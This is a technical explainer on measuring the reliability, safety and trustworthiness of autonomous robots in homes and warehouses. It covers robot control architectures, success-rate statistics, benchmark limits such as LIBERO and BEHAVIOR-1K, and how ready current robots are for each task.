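# Reliability and trustworthiness of autonomous robots in unstructured environments

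## What reliability and trustworthiness mean for a robot

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in them to carry out a task, without a person steering it from moment to moment. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy, and autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy, and a robot that could run a household alone would have much more.

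A robot's reliability depends heavily on where it works. In a car plant, for example, a fence keeps people away from a welding arm, a fixture holds every part in the same position, and the engineers who installed the arm also laid out the cell around it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this joint design of robot and workspace a hallmark of classical automation. The arm still corrects its motion as it works, because welding needs great precision, but its designers anticipated the variations it would meet and prepared a response to them.

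A robot may be told to clear a kitchen it has never entered. A mug may be full or empty, a drawer may stick, and a child may walk in halfway through. The kitchen is an *unstructured environment*, meaning that nobody arranged it for the robot and that its objects, layout and people vary in ways the robot's designers could not list. Many workplaces, such as warehouses and hospital corridors, fall between the fenced cell and the kitchen.

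### One pass through the control loop

Gammelli and colleagues describe an autonomous robot's work as a repeating cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Failures are easier to locate if the cycle is split into five steps: sensing, estimating the state of the world, deciding, moving, and checking the result. Suppose the kitchen robot is about to take a mug from the table to the sink.

Cameras supply images and depth, joint encoders measure the arm's posture, and force sensors register contact. Glare, a transparent glass or the robot's own arm in front of the lens can spoil the camera data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that SparkLab and several Chinese university groups published in July, warns that gradual faults are harder to catch than sudden ones, because a sensor that drifts out of calibration keeps producing plausible output while the safety margin shrinks.

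Software uses the readings to estimate the state of the world, including where the mug stands, what it rests on, whether it holds liquid, and where the people are. This estimate can be wrong even when the software recognises the mug correctly, because it may place the mug two centimetres off or miss the tray leaning against it. The estimate can also become outdated. If someone slides the mug along the table while the software is still processing the last image, the hand will close where the mug used to be.

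Next the robot chooses a step and a movement. Errors at this stage often come from the instruction. "Clear the table" doesn't specify whether to remove a half-full glass of medicine, and "the blue mug" could describe any of three mugs. Even a clear instruction usually omits important physical facts, such as how hard the robot can safely grip a paper cup. The chosen step may also be impossible, for example because a bottle blocks every path to the handle.

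When a robot's motors execute a movement, friction, wear or a wet handle can make the result differ from the command. The consequences also depend on the situation, as a lift that is harmless with an empty mug can spill coffee from a full one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this the action-consequence gap. Because of it, nobody can judge an action safe from the command alone. A correct command may also be dangerous if it arrives too late.

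Finally, the robot should check whether its action worked. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis at Brown University, Quartey (2026) points out that a command to close the gripper is not sufficient evidence that the robot is holding the object. Without a check, the robot may carry an empty hand to the sink, open it, and record the mug as cleared. Every later step then relies on a false record, and the mistake may be discovered only when it is hard to undo.

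*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives computer engineers terms for such chains. A *fault* is the cause, an *error* is the resulting wrong part of the system's state, and a *failure* occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. In the kitchen, a smear on the lens is a fault, the wrong position for the mug is an error, and the broken mug is a failure. Many errors never become failures. A second look at the mug before the fingers arrive may correct the position, which is the main benefit of running the cycle as a loop. A service also fails when its specification doesn't adequately describe the intended function, which is a constant possibility in an unstructured environment. The definitions therefore cover a robot that follows its specification exactly and throws away a child's drawing.

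Real robots run the stages in parallel and at different rates, rather than in strict order. In the textbook's example of a drone, object detection runs about 30 times per second, the three-dimensional map updates about twice per second, the trajectory planner runs about 10 times per second and the flight controller about 200. Each component uses the latest output of the others, so the drone may make a fast movement using a map that is half a second old.

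### Performance, reliability, safety, trust and trustworthiness

*Performance* is how well a robot does a task, including its speed, its quality of work and the range of jobs it can handle. *Reliability* is the probability that it does the required task correctly over a stated period or number of attempts, under stated conditions. A robot that clears the table in four minutes on a good run but breaks something in one run out of five has high performance and low reliability. A robot that takes half an hour and almost never fails has lower performance but is more reliable. A reliability figure applies only to the stated conditions, so a success rate from trials with plastic cups in an empty room does not predict the success rate with wine glasses at a family dinner.

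*Safety* is the absence of serious harm to people and their surroundings. A robot that freezes whenever something moves near it may never hurt anyone but also never finish its job, which makes it safe but unreliable. Another robot may clear the table quickly every time while swinging knives past the people sitting there. That robot is unsafe, even though it scores well on performance and on a simple count of finished tasks. Designers cannot always fully achieve both safety and reliability, and Avižienis and colleagues list safety and availability (readiness to deliver correct service) as attributes that can conflict. Stopping can also cause harm when a robot is balancing on two legs, supporting a person or holding a hot pan.

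For this reason *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sorts attempts into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures, and proposes a safe-success rate as the main measure:

$$
\text{safe-success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts completed with no unacceptable violation}}{\text{all attempts}}
$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that a robot finishes 80 of 100 attempts, but in 12 of those 80 it strikes a person or carries a knife too close to one. Its completion rate is 80% and its safe-success rate is 68%. Among the 20 failures, it matters whether the robot set everything down and stopped or dropped a pan. It also matters whether a stop was necessary, since a robot that stops without reason is of little use. The safe-success rate gives every violation the same weight, as the survey acknowledges, so evaluators need to report severity beside it.

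*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on a robot. It describes the person, so it may not match the robot's reliability. A family that has watched one flawless demonstration may let an unreliable robot handle its good glasses, but refuse a faster and more skilful one because it once startled the dog. Avižienis and colleagues define trust slightly more broadly, as accepted dependence, and add that the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. Their definition covers a patient who relies on a lifting robot with a poor safety record because no other help is available at night.

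*Trustworthiness* is the degree to which the robot's actual behaviour, and the evidence about it, justify that reliance. People can trust a robot more than is justified, as the family with the good glasses does, or less, like a grandmother who keeps a thoroughly tested robot away from her china. Trustworthiness also differs from the other properties because it requires evidence. A new robot may be highly reliable, but nobody has good grounds to depend on it until someone has tested it. An impressive demonstration of skill doesn't provide those grounds either. A month without injuries may mean that the robot is safe, or only that it did little work near people.

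### Three architectures

Engineers can connect a robot's sensing to its movement in several ways, and the choice affects how much an outsider can find out about the robot before relying on it. Three designs are useful reference points, though actual systems lie on a spectrum.

A *modular pipeline* divides the robot's work among separate programs. A perception program turns images into a list of objects and positions, a state estimator combines these over time into a map, a planner chooses the steps, and a controller drives the motors. The planner typically works with statements that are true or false, such as "the robot holds the mug", and with a model of what each action requires and changes. Picking up the mug, for example, requires a free hand and a mug within reach, and it moves the mug from the table to the hand. *Task and motion planning* searches jointly for a sequence of such steps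 and for movements that can physically carry them out. An inspector can often find the faulty module by comparing the object list, the map and the plan with the real kitchen. Software can also check the plan against written rules, for example that no liquid may pass over the laptop. The result holds only as far as the model matches the room, and engineers have traditionally had to build the model by hand for each setting. Modules that work well separately may still fail in combination when one makes assumptions that another does not meet.

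The second design replaces most of this with one learned function, called a *policy*, that maps what the robot senses and its instruction to its next actions. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a network that already links images with text, then train it on recordings of robots performing tasks. Quartey's examples include Google DeepMind's RT-2, the open-source OpenVLA, and π0 from the company Physical Intelligence. Some VLAs divide the work internally. Helix, from the humanoid maker Figure AI, pairs a large network that interprets the task with a separate fast one that produces the movements, according to *Vision-language-action models are the next leap in autonomous robotics* (Shinde, 2026). An outsider can observe the images and words that go in,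 the movements that come out, and the record of successes and failures. The network's internal numbers may encode that the mug is full, but not in a form that an inspector or another program can readily use. Some VLAs write text about the scene, the plan and the next step before they act. This text, called an *embodied chain of thought*, is readable, but its value as evidence depends on its *faithfulness*, meaning whether it reflects the process that actually produces the action.

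A *hybrid* uses a planner or a language model to direct learned skills such as grasping or opening a drawer. In SayCan, a system from Google, a language model scores how relevant each skill is to the instruction, while learned value functions estimate how feasible the skill is in the current state. The robot uses both scores to select its next skill. In Code as Policies, a language model writes a short program that calls perception and control functions. People can read the sequence or the program, in some designs before anything moves, and can notice that the robot is about to fetch the wrong mug. They cannot inspect the individual skills in the same way. The weak point is the connection between the planner and the skills, because the planner needs confirmation that the mug is in the hand before it orders the next step, and a skill that outputs only movements does not provide it. A well-formed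 plan also does not prove that the system understood the instruction, since, as Quartey notes, a formal task description can pass its logical checks and still refer to the wrong object.

Developers can add a *runtime monitor* and a *safety filter* to any of these designs. The monitor watches the robot during a task and raises an alarm when the robot is failing or about to fail. The filter alters or blocks proposed actions that would take the robot outside a defined safe set.

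### Distribution shift

All three designs depend on past conditions, through training data, hand-built models or alarm settings. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions under which engineers trained or calibrated a system and those in which it operates. For example, a policy trained on recordings of opaque mugs in daylight may have to handle glass tumblers under a single lamp. The welding cell's fence and fixtures exist largely to prevent such differences, but nobody can hold conditions fixed in a home.

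Shift can also come from the robot itself. Gears wear, cameras move in their mounts, and owners install a new gripper or a software update. The robot's own behaviour is a less obvious source. The demonstrations people record for it mostly show tasks going well, so if it nudges the mug onto its side, it faces a scene that the recordings hardly contain. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it further from anything familiar. A small slip can therefore grow into a failure even in a kitchen that looked ordinary at the start.

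### Why trustworthiness belongs to the deployed system

The same policy can succeed in one kitchen and fail in the next, so it makes little sense to call it trustworthy without specifying the environment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* extends this point into a general framework that treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system, which no single model, component or benchmark score can establish. It argues that good components can still form a bad system. For example, accurate perception does not ensure a safe plan, a stable controller will carry out a dangerous plan smoothly, and two redundant sensors may fail together because they share a power supply.

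The framework divides the work into four layers. The model proposes actions. The surrounding system of sensors, computers, motors and brakes carries them out or limits the damage when they go wrong. The evidence layer establishes what the robot can do and under which conditions. The deployment layer keeps checking that those conditions still hold and can restrict or stop the robot when they do not. A claim that a robot is trustworthy must therefore specify its configuration, its tasks, its environment, the people who may command or interrupt it, and the supporting evidence. A label such as "indoor operation" is too broad because it leaves out the objects, the loads and how close people come to the robot.

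Safety engineers have long judged safety in relation to a system's use and surroundings. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that the same humanoid robot poses quite different risks in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so limits on force are essential. In the factory the people at risk are likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. Engineers usually present this judgment as a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. For an autonomous robot, the analysis has to cover whether the machine is safe when it works as intended, as well as what happens when a part breaks.

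Researchers disagree about how far to take this view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that for AI in general, questions about a model's safety are seldom meaningful unless they specify its context. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they expect the argument to apply less strongly to other problems such as accidents. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures belong in the model and that blanket statements are unhelpful. The two positions are compatible for robots. A policy that avoids pouring water near electronics is an improvement in almost any house, but it does not determine how safe a particular robot is in a particular house.

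The four-layer framework is a synthesis of earlier work and a proposal. It is supported by engineering argument and precedents such as self-driving cars, but no experiment compares robots deployed with and without all four layers. It is also demanding to apply to general-purpose machines. McDermid and colleagues report from work on an electric vehicle motor that it is difficult to analyse a component apart from its use, because the analysis has to cover every use and the uses vary so much. A company that sells one robot into thousands of homes has the same problem on a larger scale. It can define a range of kitchens narrow enough to test, which excludes many customers, or make a broad claim that its tests do not cover.

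## How reliability is measured and how much testing a claim needs

### Success over a chain of steps

A household job is a chain of steps, and one failed step can spoil all of it. Suppose that clearing a table takes $n$ steps, that the robot completes each one with probability $p$, and that the steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The robot then finishes the job with probability

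$$P(\text{task succeeds}) = p^n$$

Small differences in $p$ matter a great deal once $n$ is large.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 20 steps, one retry at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | over 99.9% |

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers that has not been peer reviewed, argues that evaluators of long tasks should measure step reliability and recovery separately. Its example is a task of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, which a robot that never recovers from errors would complete about 37% of the time. A robot that makes errors more often but usually recovers could get the same end-to-end score.

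Recovery is worth measuring because it has a large effect. If the robot may try each step twice, a step fails only when both attempts fail. At 95% success per attempt, that happens once in 400 steps, and the 20-step job succeeds $(1 - 0.05^2)^{20} \approx 95\%$ of the time. A robot with 99% success per step and no retries completes the same job about 82% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the robot detects every failure, that a failure leaves the scene unchanged, and that the second attempt is independent of the first. If the robot detects only half of its failures, the 95% falls to about 59%. If the cause of the first failure, such as glare on a glass, reduces the second attempt's chance of success to 50%, the result is about 60%. Some failures, such as dropping a wine glass, make a second attempt impossible.

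Steps within a job are seldom independent either. A robot that never fails in half of all kitchens and completes only 90% of steps in the other half would average 95% per step. It would finish 56% of its 20-step jobs, rather than the 36% given by $p^n$, because its failures are concentrated in the difficult kitchens. The formula is therefore a useful first estimate, but only trials of the whole job can confirm it.

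### Failures over time

Someone who wants a robot to work all day needs reliability figures per hour as well as per attempt. *Mean time between failures* (MTBF) is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, the probability that the robot runs for a period $t$ without one is $e^{-t/\text{MTBF}}$. A robot with an MTBF of 20 hours therefore has a 67% chance of completing an eight-hour shift without a failure, and only a 37% chance of running for the full 20 hours without one.

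*Availability* is the share of time during which the robot is ready to work:

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{mean time between failures}}{\text{mean time between failures} + \text{mean time to repair}}$$

*Availability* is the share of the day that the owner can count on the robot to work. *Interventions per hour* measures how much human attention the robot needs. A robot can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. A robot that breaks down every 20 hours and takes two hours to repair has an availability of 91%. Another that gets stuck after every four minutes of work, and takes a bystander ten seconds to free, has an availability of 96%, but it needs about 14 interventions an hour, so somebody has to stay beside it.

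Research papers seldom report such figures. One exception is PhAIL, a leaderboard from the company Positronic that ranks robot policies by units per hour and mean time between failures instead of success rate (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). *Introducing PhAIL* describes a test in which four VLAs each ran hundreds of times on the same arm, moving items from one tote to another, with an operator who did not know which model was running. Positronic's own slides, *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), report that the time between human assists was about four minutes and that the best model's throughput was 5% of a person's.

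Interpreting the time between assists requires knowing the robot's throughput, since a slow robot has fewer chances to fail in an hour. If two robots each fail once an hour, but one picks 30 items in that time and the other picks 300, the second fails a tenth as often per item. A plot of the share of attempts completed within a given time shows both speed and failure, because the curve levels off below 100% when some attempts never succeed.

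### What a small number of trials can show

Suppose the kitchen robot clears the table in 17 of 20 trials. The observed success rate is 85%, but the true rate could be quite different. If it were 62%, about one such evaluation in 40 would produce 17 or more successes. If it were 97%, 17 or fewer successes would be equally rare. The rates between these limits form the 95% *confidence interval*, so the robot may fail in as many as 38% of its attempts or as few as 3%.

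This way of finding the limits is called the exact Clopper–Pearson method. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends it or the similar Wilson interval when the rate is close to 0 or 1, where the usual textbook approximation is unreliable.

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many trials. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, ten trials leave an uncertainty of roughly 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. Its developers recommend at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about individual tasks, which reduces the uncertainty to about ten points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, also gives a figure of about 100 trials for physical robots. Many of the real-robot studies covered by *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* report just 10 to 20 trials per task,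 and only 16.7% of the surveyed papers give confidence intervals or anything comparable.

A perfect record also leaves room for doubt. If the robot fails with probability $f$, it completes $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

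A robot that completes 20 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 14%. A claim of 99% reliability needs about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim of 99.9% needs about 3,000, which take 250 hours at five minutes each. If one trial fails, the 99.9% claim needs roughly 4,750 trials. Safety standards require dangerous failures to be much rarer still.

These calculations hold only for independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), an industrial benchmark in which the robot does several jobs without a reset, warns that each job depends on how earlier jobs left the scene. Evaluators who treat the jobs as independent observations will underestimate their uncertainty, so they should count runs instead or correct for the dependence.

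*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that the sample size for claims about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects tested. If a robot lifts ten kinds of mug 300 times each without a slip, it has completed 3,000 trials but has been tested on only ten mugs. Even if the evaluator picked those mugs at random, the robot might still fail on about a quarter of all mug designs. Likewise, a company that tests a kitchen robot in five homes has a sample of five, however long the robot works in each.

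Reporting only the best of several runs inflates the measured success rate, even when each run is counted carefully. *SkillWeaver* (2026), a project on generating robot training data, ran each evaluation several times and openly reported the best run. On one of its benchmarks, each task has 24 episodes, so a single episode moves the score by about four percentage points. If episodes varied independently, a policy that succeeds half the time would average about 62% when only the best of five such runs was reported.

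### Comparing two policies

Developers often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% success rate takes about 356 independent trials of each, if the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist and a 20% chance of missing the real one.

Few laboratories run that many trials on hardware. An ordinary significance test is not valid if a team runs 20 trials, checks the result, and adds more when the difference is not yet significant, because each check is another opportunity for a chance difference to appear. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) applied a standard test after every trial in simulation, and its rate of false alarms rose above the stated limit.

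Their remedy, called STEP, is a *sequential test*, which lets the evaluator check the results after each pair of trials. The evaluator first chooses an acceptable error rate and a maximum number of trials. Software then works out, for every possible tally of successes, whether to declare a winner or continue. It spreads the permitted error evenly over the planned trials, so that the total error across all the checks stays within the chosen rate.

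In a towel-folding experiment with success rates of 56% and 92%, STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials per policy, instead of the 50 the team ran. It could not confirm a smaller difference in the results of a policy called Octo, which put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials when other objects seldom cluttered the scene and in 59% when clutter was more frequent. If those were the true rates, the evaluator would need to allow for about 500 trials per condition to confirm the difference. Ten or twenty trials can therefore reveal a large improvement but are nearly useless for detecting a small one.

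A later test, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, call N-SCORE, also handles partial credit. It keeps a running total of evidence, $X$, which starts at 1 and changes after every pair of trials:

$$X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{old}}\,\bigl[1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\bigr]$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policies, each between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the software sets before it sees the result. The total behaves like the money of a gambler who repeatedly bets part of it on the new policy. If the new policy is no better, the money is not expected to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake is at most one in 20. An evaluator who stops at 20 and concludes that the new policy is better therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a constant weight of 0.5, eight trials in which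 only the new policy succeeds are enough to pass 20, since $1.5^8 \approx 26$.

The team replayed data from five hardware tasks for which the original experimenters had planned 500 trials. STEP needed 376 with pass-or-fail scores, and N-SCORE needed 286 with credit for completed subtasks. In the apple-cutting task, partial credit gave an answer after 29 trials per policy, while pass-or-fail scores had still given none after 50.

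The quicker test, however, compares average progress rather than how often the robot finishes the job. A policy that always stops after completing 90% of a job has a higher average than one that finishes 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing, but most owners would prefer the second. Both tests also assume independent trials under representative conditions, and no statistical method can make up for testing in unrepresentative kitchens.

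### LIBERO and the problem of near-perfect scores

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials. In LIBERO, one of the most widely used simulated benchmarks, a robot arm follows written instructions to move objects around a tabletop. The benchmark contains 130 tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Developers usually train their model further on these demonstrations and then test it from a fixed set of starting positions, according to *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026). *DeepInsight II* (2026) reports that a standard evaluation runs 50 episodes on each of 40 tasks, or 2,000 episodes per model.

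Leading models now score so high on LIBERO that the benchmark barely distinguishes them. The six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) all scored between 96.5% and 98.1%. At 97%, the sampling error over 2,000 episodes is about ±0.75 percentage points, so two models have to differ by more than a point before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The remaining differences are mostly in the longer tasks, as one would expect if errors compound. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 97 to 99 of 100 episodes on each of three LIBERO suites but in 87 of 100 on the suite of long tasks.

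It is also unclear what ability a high score demonstrates. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that three models reach the top range on LIBERO with no prior training on robot data. LIBERO can therefore no longer show what such training adds. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* asks how well a program could perform by retrieving the demonstrations most similar to the current scene and combining their recorded actions.

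The LIBERO benchmark's tests closely resemble its training data. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) therefore uses it for controlled comparisons between designs, not as evidence of robustness. Scores fall sharply when researchers move the camera or change the robot's starting pose.

A LIBERO score may predict little about performance on other tasks. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026) ran five LIBERO-trained models 360 times each on simulated factory tasks, and no run succeeded. The models had not been trained for those tasks, so the result does not show that they could never learn them. It does show that a model can perform near-perfectly on one set of tabletop tasks and succeed less than 1% of the time on another.

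### When a simulated score predicts a real one

A simulator is useful for judging real robots if policies that do well in it also do well outside it. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, found that existing simulated benchmarks correlate poorly with the real performance of recent general-purpose policies. Their alternative uses software to turn a two-to-five-minute video of the real scene into a realistic three-dimensional copy with surfaces that a physics engine can use. They then train each policy briefly on other simulated scenes, so that it adjusts to the look of simulation without practising the test task.

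The average correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.9, where 1 would mean that the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.96, between its simulated results for picking up objects and 752 real trials. Its correlations for opening and closing things are also positive but less certain, because fewer real trials were available.

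These results support using calibrated simulators to rank policies, but they do not show that a policy with a 95% success rate in simulation will succeed 95% of the time in the real world. A simulator that overstated every policy's success rate by 30 points would still correlate perfectly with real-world results. Each policy also counts as only one data point, so a correlation across a few policies has a small sample size, no matter how many episodes were run for each policy.

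Calibration does not automatically carry over to new cases either. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that SimplerEnv, a simulator modelled on particular robots, predicted real results well for its original set-ups but failed for recent VLAs. SimplerEnv also cannot handle policies that use a wrist-mounted camera.

Measuring an absolute success rate still requires real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still obtain a valid confidence interval. One approach runs the same situations in both settings, measures the simulator's error, and uses it to correct the average from the larger set of simulated trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* puts the saving at no more than a quarter of the hardware trials when the paired results agree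 closely, and at nothing when they are unrelated.

### What a final-state score leaves out

Even an accurate success rate depends on what counts as success. One benchmark in *SkillWeaver* originally counted a trial as a success even if the robot put an object in place and never let go of it, so *SkillWeaver* also required the robot to release the object. The problem is greater in long household tasks, where much can go wrong before the end.

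Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, examined RLC and Comet, the two leading entries in the 2025 competition on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities in furnished homes and other buildings. Both entries build on π0.5. The study used the competition's 50 tasks, each with ten variations in the starting positions of the robot and objects.

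BEHAVIOR-1K describes the goal of each task as a list of conditions, such as "the jar is inside the cabinet". A run succeeds if all of them hold at the end. Otherwise it earns a Q-score equal to the fraction of conditions that hold. The score doesn't depend on how the robot met the conditions, so a robot can drop a mixer on the floor, pick it up, put it in the cabinet and receive full credit.

Rasouli and colleagues proposed two stricter scores. For a task with $N$ goal conditions and $M$ supporting objects, such as a chopping board or a table,

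$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i, \qquad sQ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,p_i\,h_i, \qquad seQ = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,p_i\,h_i + \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j}{N+M}$$

Every symbol inside the sums is 1 or 0. The term $g_i$ is 1 if condition $i$ holds at the end. The placement term $p_i$ is 0 if something that should stand upright, such as a bottle, tilts by more than 30 degrees. The handling term $h_i$ is 0 if the robot drops or mishandles a fragile, electrical, filled or cooked item. The term $s_j$ is 0 if the robot knocks down a supporting object or shifts it by more than ten centimetres. Touching the object does not by itself lower $s_j$, because a robot often has to touch a table to pick up a cup.

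In one example, the robot has to put three appliances into a cabinet and close the door. It puts all three away but leaves the door open, so its Q-score is 0.75. Because it dropped the mixer on the way, its sQ is 0.50.

The team reran both entries on 20 moderately difficult tasks that involve supporting objects.

| Average over 20 tasks | RLC | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.256 | 0.192 |
| sQ | 0.239 | 0.173 |
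| seQ if no supporting object were disturbed | 0.395 | 0.338 |
| seQ | 0.356 | 0.304 |
| Violations involving target objects, per task | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Violations involving supporting objects, per task | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Counting unsafe handling removed about 7% of RLC's credit and 10% of Comet's. Some tasks had larger drops. Comet's score for rearranging the kitchen fell from 0.20 to 0.05. The scores understate unsafe behaviour because a robot that drops a plate and never completes the step has no credit to lose. The direct counts include such cases. RLC mishandled target objects in 17 of the 20 tasks and Comet in 16. Comet averaged 4.8 violations while cooking bacon, yet its Q-score and sQ were identical.

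The seQ needs careful reading because it is higher than the Q-score for both entries. It gives credit for every supporting object that stays in place, so a robot can score points by doing nothing. RLC completed none of the goals in the cabbage-cooking task and still received a seQ of 0.389. This is best compared with the 0.556 it would have received in the same run if it had disturbed nothing.

The study also found that the results were hard to reproduce. Using the winning entry's published model and random seeds, Rasouli and colleagues got scores that differed from the official ones by more than 27% on three tasks. They suspect small changes in lighting and shadows between simulator runs, though they did not isolate the cause. Chance may also have contributed, since each task had only ten trials. In about half of the scenarios, the official attempts tended to either succeed completely or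 fail completely, so an average score describes few of them.

Eight robotics experts each reviewed a share of 500 videos of RLC to find out why attempts failed. Failed grasps affected the most tasks, often because the robot had to move an object before it could grip it, as with a book lying flat on a table. Collisions were also frequent, mostly with objects the robot was not handling. Some errors concerned the task itself, such as filling both hands before opening the cabinet the robot needed to put things in, or placing a chicken on a shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge.

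All of this comes from simulation, where most objects are rigid and food and cloth do not behave realistically. The safety scores also cover only the objects listed in the task description, so knocking over an unlisted lamp does not lower any of them.

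## How reliable robots are now, task by task

About five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to industry figures in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Most of them follow a script or a remote operator, so their record is a poor guide to how reliable autonomous robots are. There is less evidence on robots that sense and decide for themselves, and much of it comes from the companies that build them.

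Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed that evidence for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. They chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, they looked for the best-performing robot of any shape, considered its success rate, speed, cost and ability to handle new places and objects, and assigned the task to one of five levels.

| Readiness level | Meaning | Tasks |
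|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC case; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities work reasonably reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
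| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality | Picking and placing varied items in a warehouse; navigating underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached real-world deployment by February 2026, compared with one of the 11 object-handling tasks. The ratings are judgements based on demonstrations, deployments and conversations with roboticists rather than new trials. They describe the best robot for each task, so an ordinary robot may do worse.

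### Why navigation and warehouse picking came first

Rivière and Denain think robots are more reliable at navigation than at manipulation mainly because navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course and still arrive, but a robot hand that far off will miss a glass or knock it over. A navigating robot also has no contact forces to manage, and its behaviour in simulation carries over to the real world more dependably.

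Wheeled robots have delivered meals for Uber Eats in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and drones deliver food in a few American cities. Practitioners told Rivière and Denain that the drones are highly reliable because they fly above most obstacles. Food delivery tolerates small errors, but the wheeled robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road, where they can cause harm. All these services operate in small zones.

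Underwater vehicles inspect pipes and cables commercially. Their makers publish no official reliability figures, but Rivière and Denain infer reliability "well above 99%" from several years of use by multiple organisations. This inference is weaker than a measurement because customers may keep paying for a vehicle that sometimes fails if they can send it down again.

Warehouse picking requires precise contact, but the operator can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items as different as books and bags of sweets between storage compartments. It works in a zone without people, at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it cannot handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

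Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of such systems above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. A warehouse robot that picks 5,000 items a day would fail 50 times a day at 99% and five times at 99.9%. General-purpose models have not matched either figure. In Positronic's tote-picking test, four vision-language-action models needed human help about every four minutes.

Package sorting has advanced since the assessment, at least in speed. Rivière and Denain described a one-hour uncut video in which a humanoid from Figure AI, the maker of Helix, sorted packages at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. In May 2026, Figure had a newer robot compete with an intern for ten hours. The robot sorted 12,732 packages (2.83 seconds each) and the intern sorted 12,924 (2.79 seconds each), according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot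 nearly matches intern in sorting test*.

Throughput doesn't measure the error rate. *Scaling Helix*, an earlier report from Figure itself, reported that about 95% of packages had their barcodes facing the right way. At that rate, more than 600 packages in the ten-hour contest would have faced the wrong way.

### Folding clothes and turning keys

Some robots fold cloth with high reported success rates, even though it changes shape whenever they touch it. DYNA Robotics reported that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention and a 99.4% success rate, or about five badly folded napkins. The company also reported that in commercial laundry work, its robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Rivière and Denain relay both sets of company figures. The napkin run was long enough to estimate the success rate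 to within about half a percentage point, but only for similar napkins under similar conditions.

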